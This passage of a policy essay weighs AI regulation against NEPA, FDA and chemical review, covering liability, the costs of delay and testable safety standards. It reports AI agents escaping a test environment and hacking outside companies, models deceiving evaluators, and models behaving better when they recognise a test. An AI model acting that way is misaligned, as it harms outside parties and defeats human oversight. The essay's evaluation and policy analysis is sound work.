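Other legislators have focused on damages. In October, Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, published a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate proposal goes further in some cases. Product-liability plaintiffs often have to show that the maker could have used a safer design, but the proposal would drop this requirement if the design was "manifestly unreasonable" (Barnes & Thornburg,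 *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*).

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wants strict liability for frontier developers. Its model bill would allow class actions and give people six years to sue after they discover an injury. By contrast, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published its safety protocol and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Publishing a protocol would then be very valuable to a company, even if the protocol did little to make the model safer. The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to a committee in May.

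Supporters of liability say it avoids a problem with licensing, which requires regulators to judge how dangerous a model is before they approve it. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argues that liability works without any advance agreement on the danger. A company that thinks its model is safe can release it and pay damages if it turns out to be wrong. In a commentary on a 2024 California bill, the institute adds that companies facing strict liability would ask how to make a system safe, not just which requirements they have to meet.

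Liability would also correct some of a developer's bias towards early release, because a company that had to pay for all the damage its model caused would weigh that damage when deciding whether to test for another month. The incentive is weaker for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover.

Congress could combine liability with approval. In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

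### What limits on suits would cost

The simplest way to prevent NEPA-style lawsuits is to let only the government enforce the law. This works badly if the government doesn't try, as happened with New York City's law on hiring audits. Outsiders can rarely force an agency to do more. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the FDA to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for executions. The Supreme Court ruled that courts generally can't review a federal agency's decision not to enforce a law.

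Captured regulators are harder to correct than slow ones, because both the company and the agency are happy with the arrangement. This is why Metcalf and colleagues wanted affected people to have the right to contest AI assessments. An environmental group with evidence that an agency ignored a danger can at least take that evidence to court. If only the attorney general could sue over an AI developer's false safety report, a group with equally good evidence could do little more than publicise it.

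The July FRONTIER Act spreads this power among more officials. State attorneys general who opt in can receive developers' incident reports and sue without waiting for the US attorney general. A governor's party or local voters may want stricter enforcement than the White House does. But if the US attorney general sues over the same violation, the state's case has to pause while the federal one continues. An administration that wanted to protect a company could sue first and accept a cheap settlement. The public can also report safety incidents, but the Under Secretary doesn't have to review those reports.

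Short filing periods damage accountability less than limits on who can sue do. The new permitting law allows 150 days for suits over environmental reviews. That period would give an AI developer little certainty, since its model might have a successor by then. A 30-day limit would fit the pace of releases better, but evidence of a bad review might not emerge until later. Congress could make an exception if the developer or regulator had hidden the evidence.

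Judges could also let a model stay on the market while the regulator corrected its work, as the judge let the mine at Thacker Pass go ahead. This makes sense if the regulator forgot to publish part of its reasoning, but less so if it skipped a test of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, because nobody would know whether the result would have changed the decision. In that case, the judge could give the regulator two weeks to run the test and suspend the licence if it missed the deadline. Leaving every licence in force would remove most of the delay, but it would give the regulator less reason to do the work properly the first time.

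A law could also let outsiders sue over inaction but not over approvals. Courts can already order a federal agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, such as issuing a rule by a deadline. The Clean Air Act also lets citizens sue polluters directly after 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case in court. A similar provision for AI could let an advocacy group sue over a missing audit or incident report while the model stayed on sale. It would do little about a regulator that met every deadline but approved every model, because no outsider could ask a judge to cancel an approval.

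## Does the risk of catastrophe justify delay?

Critics of NEPA see each month of delay as a harm, but some supporters of AI regulation want the delay. They think AI could cause a catastrophe and that developers need more time to prevent one. If the catastrophe would be bad enough, waiting a few months would be worthwhile even if it made the catastrophe only slightly less likely. A delay that didn't lower the risk would only do harm, and nobody has measured how much a month of delay reduces the risk.

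### The precautionary argument

The case for delay usually has four steps.

1. Advanced AI could do vast and permanent harm, for example by helping someone start a pandemic or by escaping human control.
2. Nobody can calculate the probability of such harm, but it is too high to ignore.
3. Waiting costs less and is easier to reverse. A developer can release a delayed model later, but can't recall a model that attackers have already copied.
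4. Doubt should therefore count against release, and the developer should have to show that the model is safe.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson defends acting on a probability that nobody can calculate. He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of human extinction, or something equally bad, at 10% or more. He accepts that these are guesses, but says experts can base them on past events. They can separately estimate how likely it is that someone will build AI more capable than people, that its goals will conflict with ours, and that it would then wipe us out, as humans and invasive animals have wiped out other species. Multiplying the three gives the overall risk. But this doesn't narrow the answer much, because if each estimate could be anything from 20% to 80%, the overall risk could be anything from under 1%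 to 51%.

Tokson thinks regulators in this position should follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with a choice between two gambles. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble looks wiser.

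The step about the burden of proof is the most demanding, and it doesn't follow automatically from the others. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) quotes a mild and a strong version of the principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed only that scientific uncertainty was no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. In the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, a group that included scientists and environmental activists put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. A legislator who accepted the Rio version could support safety tests and emergency powers without banning every model that hasn't been proved safe.

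AI proposals vary in the same way. White House adviser Kevin Hassett's phrase "proven safe" is close to Wingspread. In June, Amodei wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that fell short of "high standards of safety", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November, Stanton reports, he was asking for a power to block models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public". A model with inconclusive test results could be blocked under the June wording but would probably be allowed under the November wording. Since no test can show that a model is safe in every situation, a literal demand for proof would amount to a permanent ban.

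### Advocates who want to slow AI down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures the next day, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories said that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked for the means to slow down if it becomes necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. One of them warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

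A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training as a result. Altman, who had usually argued for faster progress, said afterwards that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

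This incident also helped change Amodei's mind. In his September essay, he wrote that a more capable swarm of agents with similar goals could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His other reason for changing his mind was that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

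He thinks a pause in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, would have made little sense. The models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any serious way, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show these behaviours, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

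In November he proposed a rule to gain some of that time. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen that wait substantially. Customers could still use the new model during the wait, so the rule would mainly delay later models. The draft SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast companies' models improve.

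Amodei's rule would delay advanced AI by much less than a year. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by about four months. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the company's previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The estimates aren't independent, because both rely on a model built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project.

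Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock estimate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days if it applied throughout. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its own security and the model's alignment (how well the model's goals match its developers' intentions). Lifland's group calculates that this postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days because other research continues, but it suspects the true figure is a little higher.

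Some advocates think all this is far too little. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China, and expects it would take many years to make the risk very small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Amodei argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

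Congress didn't pass NEPA to slow construction, so evidence that it does counts against the law. A waiting period for AI is meant to cause delay, so the same evidence would show that the rule was working as intended. Supporters of a waiting period still have to explain what people will do with the extra time and why this will reduce the risk.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle can't guide anyone, because every option carries some risk and the principle therefore forbids them all. If regulators must avoid any step that might do serious harm, they can't allow the release of a model that might help hackers. They also can't block it, because it might find the flaws that hackers are about to exploit or help develop a life-saving drug.

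Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain of the same size, so harm from a new product troubles them more than benefits they never received. They may also focus on how terrible an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is. Arguing for delay by listing only the dangers of release is the same mistake, as is arguing against delay by listing only the benefits of AI.

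Sunstein's later work is more sympathetic to precaution than critics of AI regulation might expect. *‘We simply do not know’* (Sunstein, 2024) considers what regulators should do when they can name the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. He thinks maximin, or choosing the option with the least bad worst case, makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and people lose little by avoiding it. AI doesn't clearly meet the last condition, since eliminating its worst cases would mean giving up enormous gains in health, wealth and safety. A country that tried to eliminate every conceivable catastrophe could also run out of money before dealing with more ordinary dangers that are almost certain to happen.

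Even so, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when catastrophe is a real possibility, nobody knows its probability and it would be unwise to wait for more information before regulating. He names AI as one example. His reasoning supports a short delay much better than a permanent ban, because a short delay requires people to give up far less.

### What people lose during a delay

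Waiting could do the most harm by delaying medical progress. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, compares building superintelligence to surgery that might kill a patient who will certainly die without it.

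His simplest calculation assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about another 1,400 years. Suppose it also had a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. The average person would gain from building it if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

That result assumes extraordinary medical advances and counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom notes that he has previously found that very long delays can be justified for their sake. The calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When he adds the option of waiting for safer technology, a delay is often best in his model, usually one of less than ten years. He favours moving quickly until the technology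 is ready and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Delay can also weaken defence against attacks. Amodei accepts that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for stopping other AI systems that are built carelessly or used maliciously. His waiting period would let defenders use a new model immediately, while a rule requiring approval before release might not.

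### Calculating whether delay pays

As with an extra month of tests, a delay pays when the expected damage it prevents is greater than the cost of waiting:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*

Here *p*₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the delay, *p*₁ is the probability with it, *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, and *C* is the cost of waiting. Whether the risk justifies delay can depend entirely on the assumptions.

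Suppose a regulator holds back a model for 90 days to reduce the risk of a cyberattack. The model would be worth $2 billion a month to its users, so the delay costs about $6 billion. Without the delay, there is a 1% chance that the model causes an attack that does $300 billion of damage, the scale Amodei fears. If the delay halves that chance, it prevents an expected $1.5 billion of damage, a quarter of its cost. Even if it removed the risk completely, it would prevent an expected $3 billion, half its cost.

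**Human extinction.** Gould and Bostock estimate that a waiting period would postpone superintelligence by 126 days. The delay would do the most harm if superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived. In that case, at 170,000 deaths a day, about 21 million people would die because of the delay. But the world has about 8.3 billion people, so cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% would save an expected 83 million lives. Even in this worst case, the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.26 percentage points.

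| Effect of the delay on the risk | Cyberattack (1% risk at first) | Extinction (10% risk at first) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Net loss of $6 billion | Net loss of 21 million lives |
| Cuts it by a tenth | Net loss of $5.7 billion | Net gain of 62 million lives |
| Cuts it by half | Net loss of $4.5 billion | Net gain of 394 million lives |

The top row shows that high stakes alone don't justify delay. If companies spend the time writing documents that change nothing, the delay isn't justified in either case. Suppose you think a procedure has some chance of cutting the extinction risk from 10% to 9%, and will otherwise achieve nothing. Under these assumptions, it is worth supporting only if that chance is better than about one in four.

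When the possible loss is as large as extinction, a regulator could easily justify almost any procedure, even a fourth round of public comments, by assuming that it lowers the risk a little. The claim that a particular procedure reduces the risk therefore needs its own evidence, however large the possible disaster.

### Does waiting make AI safer?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models this question by imagining a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, developing stronger AI models and researching safety. A capable model could do harm in any month the company operates it, and each advance to a stronger model adds a separate danger because nobody knows how the new one will behave.

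Slowing AI development spreads the same advances over a longer period. The advances are just as dangerous, and existing models have more time to cause harm, so a slowdown without extra safety work can make a catastrophe more likely. Safety research makes one less likely, because what researchers learn now also protects people from later models.

In Gan's main scenario, the company would take 18 months at full speed to build AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of a catastrophic loss of control along the way. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed monthly limit allows. To meet the limit, researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole effort would take about 17 months.

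The company has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus another year before a rival catches up. That leaves room for 17 months of safety research. If the research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and no rule could both keep the danger below the limit and let the company finish in time.

One policy in the model begins with safety research and then runs the original development schedule. It lowers the risk of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two. These figures come from a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they are not a forecast. Whether the policy works depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

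Bostrom's model has a similar result. If safety research makes hardly any progress, waiting gains little and going ahead is usually better. If the research progresses very quickly, a short wait is enough. The longest delays make sense when progress is between those extremes.

Amodei believes that today's models offer "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which is a reason to expect useful research during his waiting period, but the wait wouldn't by itself require any. A company could spend all 60 days using its previous model to make the next one more capable, and Gould and Bostock's estimate assumes that this work on capabilities continues. Amodei's other proposals, including mandatory tests and outside evaluators working inside companies, would have to ensure that safety improved.

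### Would foreign developers catch up?

A delay can also fail because someone else builds the dangerous system first. Suppose that without a delay, an American company is certain to build it first, with a 10% risk of catastrophe. A delay lowers that risk to 9% but creates a 10% chance that a foreign rival builds the system first, with a 20% risk. The total risk is then 90% of 9% plus 10% of 20%, or 10.1%, which is slightly higher than without the delay.

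Amodei wants to prevent this by slowing China down too. According to Stanton, he would stop shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, block its remote access to data centres and protect American models from theft. He would also crack down on distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. These measures might preserve enough of a lead to allow a delay of a few months, though open-weight models are already only months behind. Lifland's many years of delay would need an agreement with China.

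In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Koonin, a physicist and former Energy Department official, doubts that such an agreement could work. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but he thinks controlling the development of more powerful AI is much harder, for three reasons.

Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for the reactors and enrichment plants that a nuclear weapons programme needs, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. Countries also tend to break agreements that become expensive to keep. Koonin cites climate treaties, and expects AI agreements to fare worse because AI brings military power as well as wealth. Giving up nuclear weapons would change little in most countries' daily life,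 whereas restraint on AI means giving up better diagnoses, new drugs and higher crop yields. He expects doctors, farmers and many others to oppose that restraint, so that no government could keep it up for long.

Koonin exaggerates when he writes that a credit card and a cloud account are enough to do this work. Training a frontier model is far too expensive for that, and it is hard to hide from the data centre's owner. His point about copying is much stronger. A country that can't secretly train a frontier model may still be able to steal one, or download one that is a few months older.

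His argument is also weaker against a delay that covers only American companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which is subject to American law. Better safeguards at OpenAI would have prevented that attack whatever China was doing. Koonin replies that slowing Western companies without slowing others is "strategic abdication". This is a good objection to a delay of several years, but a weaker one to a delay shorter than the American lead.

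He would make companies keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents instead of seeking approval before release. A government body could read these records in confidence and require fixes. He would also spend more on defending vital infrastructure and on research into how AI models work internally. But he warns that record-keeping rules often become convoluted bureaucracy and, at worst, "compliance theater". His own proposal could therefore fail the way New York City's audits did.

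### What NEPA's record suggests

NEPA's record gives opponents of delay two arguments. Much of the defensive material in impact statements probably did nothing for the environment, and the law has also held up projects that would have helped it, including solar farms. While a solar farm waits, power stations may burn more coal and gas, but the people reviewing its effects on desert wildlife aren't responsible for that pollution. Sunstein's objection applies because the procedure guards against harm from the new project but neglects the harm that continues without it.

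An AI regulator could make the same error by studying a new model's dangers while hospitals and security teams go on using worse tools.

The comparison with environmental projects also has a weakness that favours advocates of delay, because the damage from one badly sited solar farm or motorway is usually limited. The project may destroy a habitat or a neighbourhood, but the rest of the country survives and the next agency can learn from the mistake. If 1% of approved projects each did $100 million of unexpected damage, the damage from 1,000 approvals would total $1 billion. A country might reasonably accept that in return for building much faster.

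The same attitude would be reckless if a single mistake could not be undone. If each release of a frontier model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of at least one over 200 releases would be about 18%. A regulator facing that risk should accept many unnecessary delays to avoid one wrong approval, as long as its tests can tell dangerous models from safe ones. If they can't, the regulator will delay safe models and still approve the dangerous one, and people may take fewer precautions because they trust the approval.

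This reasoning covers only the few models that could plausibly cause such a catastrophe. It does not justify months of review for a hiring tool or a dentist's pricing scheme. Those can do real harm, but people can discover the mistake, switch the system off and compensate the victims.

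## Do safety standards and deadlines work better than open-ended review?

With a numerical safety standard, a reviewer can stop once the product has passed or failed. AI evaluators can measure some of what a model can do, but nobody can yet measure how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Deadlines have made little visible difference to environmental reviews so far. Drug approvals became much faster when deadlines came with money for more reviewers, but drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems.

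### Why a limit can end a review

NEPA's duty to consider a project's effects has no clear stopping point, as Bagley (2026) notes in *The Costs of Federal Permitting*. The most important part of the Clean Water Act instead directly limits what people may discharge. Most American sewage works, for example, must keep suspended solids in their outflow to a monthly average of no more than 30 milligrams per litre. The operator takes samples and sends the results to the regulator. An operator with an average of 28 has met the limit, and nobody can sue it for failing to consider a different river. It would be breaking the law at 35, even if it had studied the problem carefully.

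People still argue over how much pollution to allow, but mostly when the regulator writes the limit for a whole industry, instead of again for every project.

The Clean Water Act has open-ended parts too. A developer who wants to fill in a wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Bagley writes that the permit can trigger a NEPA review, a historic-preservation review and an endangered-species consultation, even if the project is otherwise private. An AI law could have the same problem if it set a clear limit and then added a general duty to consider a model's effects on society.

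### What AI tests can measure

A limit for AI would need a test whose results reflect how dangerous the system is. The tests evaluators ran in 2025 and 2026 do this better for some risks than for others.

**Biological weapons.** In April 2025, the research group SecureBio and its partners published a test on diagnosing what went wrong in virology lab experiments. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions from their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% and beat 94% of the experts. A month later, Anthropic reported a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the model was dangerous enough to need its stricter safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution.

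A laboratory trial gave a different result. The research group Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026. The trial asked 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. Models from the same year therefore seemed better than experts on one test and almost useless to novices on another. Today's models are much stronger, but a regulator would still have to decide which kind of test should count.

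Hacking ability is relatively easy to test, because evaluators can point a model at a computer system and see whether it breaks in. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that leading models could do apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth around the start of 2024. In 2026, according to Anthropic's summary of its policy proposals, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. A regulator can establish that a model has this ability but not how much damage will follow, because that depends on who uses the model and how quickly defenders fix the flaws.

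Evaluators can also measure safeguards. The British institute timed how long its specialists needed to find a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. One model took them ten minutes, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The specialists got past the safeguards of every model they tested.

Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI model. Testers can measure the abilities a model would need to escape, but those tests don't show whether it would try. The British institute found that models' success at tasks involved in copying themselves to other computers rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, published experiments that gave models a reason to deceive people or secretly break rules. The o3 model did so in 13% of tests, and in 0.4%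 after special training. Neither figure estimates how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tests to provoke misbehaviour.

Even a perfect test record can't rule out rare misbehavior. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent test runs, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time (3 divided by the number of runs). A model that handled 100 million tasks a day could still misbehave almost 300,000 times a day. To lower the upper limit to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million runs without misbehavior.

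### Models that recognise a test

That calculation assumes a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In the OpenAI and Apollo experiments, models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they were then less likely to misbehave. Some of the drop from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have come from models recognising the test. Anthropic found similar statements in about 13% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's conversations in one automated check.

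Car regulators have had a similar problem. For several years Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and fully cut pollution only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The limit was exact and the instruments worked, but laboratory results were a poor guide to emissions in normal driving. Researchers in West Virginia discovered the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

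An AI regulator could likewise compare a model's test results with its behaviour after release. This would catch a model that often cheats at small tasks, but it would come too late for one that behaved well until it had the chance to do something catastrophic.

On this evidence, a law could set standards for particular abilities and safeguards. For example, it might allow a model that can break into a set of test networks to go on general sale only if specialists need at least 40 hours to get around its safeguards. Evaluators could check that, and the review would then end. Nobody could check whether a model met a limit on the probability of catastrophe, even though such a limit would look just as precise.

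The regulator would also have to decide how much of the test to publish. Developers who know the questions can train a model to pass, but if everything is secret, as with the classified tests in the June 2026 order, they can't tell what they have to achieve. As a compromise, the regulator could publish the pass mark and the kind of task but keep the questions secret, as examiners do.

### How long standards take to write

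Writing a standard can take longer than the reviews it is supposed to shorten. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the workplace safety standards the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. A developer that replaced its model every 84 days would release about 30 models in seven years.

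Companies can also challenge a standard in court. In 1978 the same agency cut the legal limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million of workplace air to one. The oil industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court threw out the new limit because the agency hadn't shown that exposure at the old level posed a significant risk. The agency didn't issue the lower limit again until 1987. An AI regulator might find it even harder to prove a significant risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

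Writing definitions can be slow too. In 2022 Congress told companies that run vital infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Khan points out that four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents count.

The July FRONTIER Act would give the new Under Secretary 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. That is less than half the time the fastest workplace standard took. Khan warns that if Congress cancels state laws before the federal tests and standards exist, developers would be free of the old rules before the new ones work.

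Congress could write the first limits itself. In 1970 it ordered carmakers to cut two kinds of exhaust pollution by 90% within about five years, although nobody had the technology to do it. After several extensions, carmakers met those limits around 1981. But people already knew how to measure exhaust pollution when Congress set the limits. Congress could set a similar requirement for safeguards against hacking, but a limit on loss of control over AI would have to wait for a better test.

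### What deadlines did to environmental review

In June 2023 Congress gave agencies one year to finish an environmental assessment and two to finish an impact statement. An agency can extend either deadline after consulting the applicant. Thomas and colleagues call the deadlines soft, although a court can enforce the two-year limit. Legal Planet's *Will the NEPA Amendments Speed Up Permitting?* (2024) predicted that agencies would largely ignore the deadlines and noted that enforcement in court can take years.

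Agencies have become faster, but much of the improvement came before the deadline. The Council on Environmental Quality reports that 24% of the impact statements issued in 2019 took two years or less, compared with 41% in 2022, before the law passed, and 41% in 2024. C3 News Magazine reports a rise from 29% before the law to 39% since, but the earlier figure must include years when agencies were slower than in 2022. The Council said in January 2025 that it was too early to judge, since agencies had begun many of the recent statements before the deadline existed.

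The Council on Environmental Quality (2025) also collected agencies' reports of deadlines missed from June 2023 to June 2025. The reports listed 153 late assessments and only two late impact statements. The low count of impact statements means little, because an agency that began one under the new law had until at least June 2025 to finish it. Agencies could also extend a deadline instead of missing it, and they reported voluntarily. The Army Corps of Engineers accounted for 85 of the late assessments. The Bureau of Land Management, one of the two agencies that write the most of these studies, wasn't on the list.

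The page limits in the 2023 law had a modest effect. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) found that the median impact statement for an energy project fell from 260 pages to 212 after the law passed. Assessments hardly changed in length, probably because most were already within the limit. The limits don't cover appendices, so an agency can comply by moving material into them. Zapatka and Landau didn't measure whether agencies have done this.

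Since 2025 a developer has been able to pay for a shorter deadline. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Section 112 of NEPA* gives agencies 180 days for an assessment and one year for an impact statement once the developer has joined the scheme. According to the law firm Allen Matkins, the fee is 125% of what the agency expects to spend, so a $2 million study would cost the developer $2.5 million. Nobody seems to have published results yet. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tax Law's Permit Fee Seen as Speeding Environment Reviews* quotes one specialist who expects dramatically faster reviews and another who can't see how the fees would speed them up.

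Agencies can work much faster when their leaders insist. In May 2025 the Interior Department finished one assessment in 14 days, and its secretary planned to cut the time for impact statements from about two years to a month, according to E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*. This speed came from political orders rather than the deadlines in the 2023 law, and the time taken does not show how good the assessment was.

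The new permitting law is much stricter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) describes the version the Senate passed, which sets a deadline for nearly every step. If a delay lasts long enough, the head of an important permitting agency cannot travel more than 25 miles from headquarters. Agencies can excuse a delay by citing a natural disaster, a national emergency or a long government shutdown, but not a shortage of staff or money.

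*How the Permitting Deal Works* (Institute for Progress, 2026) calls the bill the most ambitious attempt in modern American history to speed up infrastructure permits. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), Bookbinder expects the deadlines, combined with new exemptions and substitute reviews, to make NEPA review "largely meaningless".

Bagley expects little from time limits in general because he thinks most of the cost of federal permitting comes from litigation-proofing. A deadline doesn't reduce agencies' fear of lawsuits, and may increase it if they have to publish a study with known gaps. Brookings (2023) also doubted that broad time limits would help. It was more hopeful about strict, automatically enforced limits for clean energy in places that officials had already identified as having little environmental value to lose. Officials have already done part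 of the study there.

### What deadlines did to drug approvals

Deadlines for drug reviews have a longer record. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In return, the agency agreed to meet deadlines, and it used the money to hire more reviewers. The median approval time for a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug still has to wait for approval, but the agency has a strong reason to be punctual because Congress must renew the fees every five years.

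In 2012, Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and three colleagues studied the unintended effects of the FDA's review deadlines. They found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in those bunches were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawals from the market and severe new warnings. Evidence from the FDA's outside advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion, when reviewers settle their remaining doubts.

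The most difficult drugs may take the longest to review, which could explain part of this pattern. FDA officials also disputed an earlier version of the finding in 2008. The deadlines may still have done more good than harm. The same year, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approvals had saved patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most about 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe.

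An AI regulator with 60 days to decide could also rush its decisions just before the deadline. For most models, the benefits of a quick decision might outweigh the mistakes, as they may have for drugs. The trade-off is worse if one mistake could be catastrophic. A law could require evaluators to run the most important tests first, so that a rush at the end affects only the less important ones.

### What should happen when a regulator misses its deadline?

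When a regulator misses a deadline, the law can either allow the product to be sold or keep it off the market, and American drug law has done both. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey of the FDA held up thalidomide by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. If she had done nothing, the drug would have gone on sale. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA to approve each new drug before it could be sold.

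Congress made a similar change for industrial chemicals in 2016. Before then, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency stepped in. Since then, it has had to wait for the agency's decision. The Government Accountability Office found that the agency finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days from 2017 to 2022. The new default wasn't the only cause of the delay, because the law also demanded more thorough decisions and the agency was short of staff. But under the old rule, an overworked agency would have let chemicals through with little scrutiny instead of keeping companies waiting.

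OpenAI wants automatic permission for AI models. Its June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, has the same title as Khan's critique of it for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, but only once it had enough expertise and capacity. If CAISI missed the deadline set by Congress for any reason, including a lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Even if CAISI finished on time, it could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model.

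Khan objects that under this requirement, a dangerous model could go on sale because CAISI had too much work. Khan suggests funding CAISI well enough to keep up, or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline. Khan accepts the value of not letting a single government censor control releases. But neither publishing a warning nor suing the developer afterwards can undo a catastrophe.

An extension would give the public a later warning rather than none, but the developer could still ignore it because OpenAI's plan wouldn't let CAISI block a model. Congress would have to add that power for an evaluation to stop a release.

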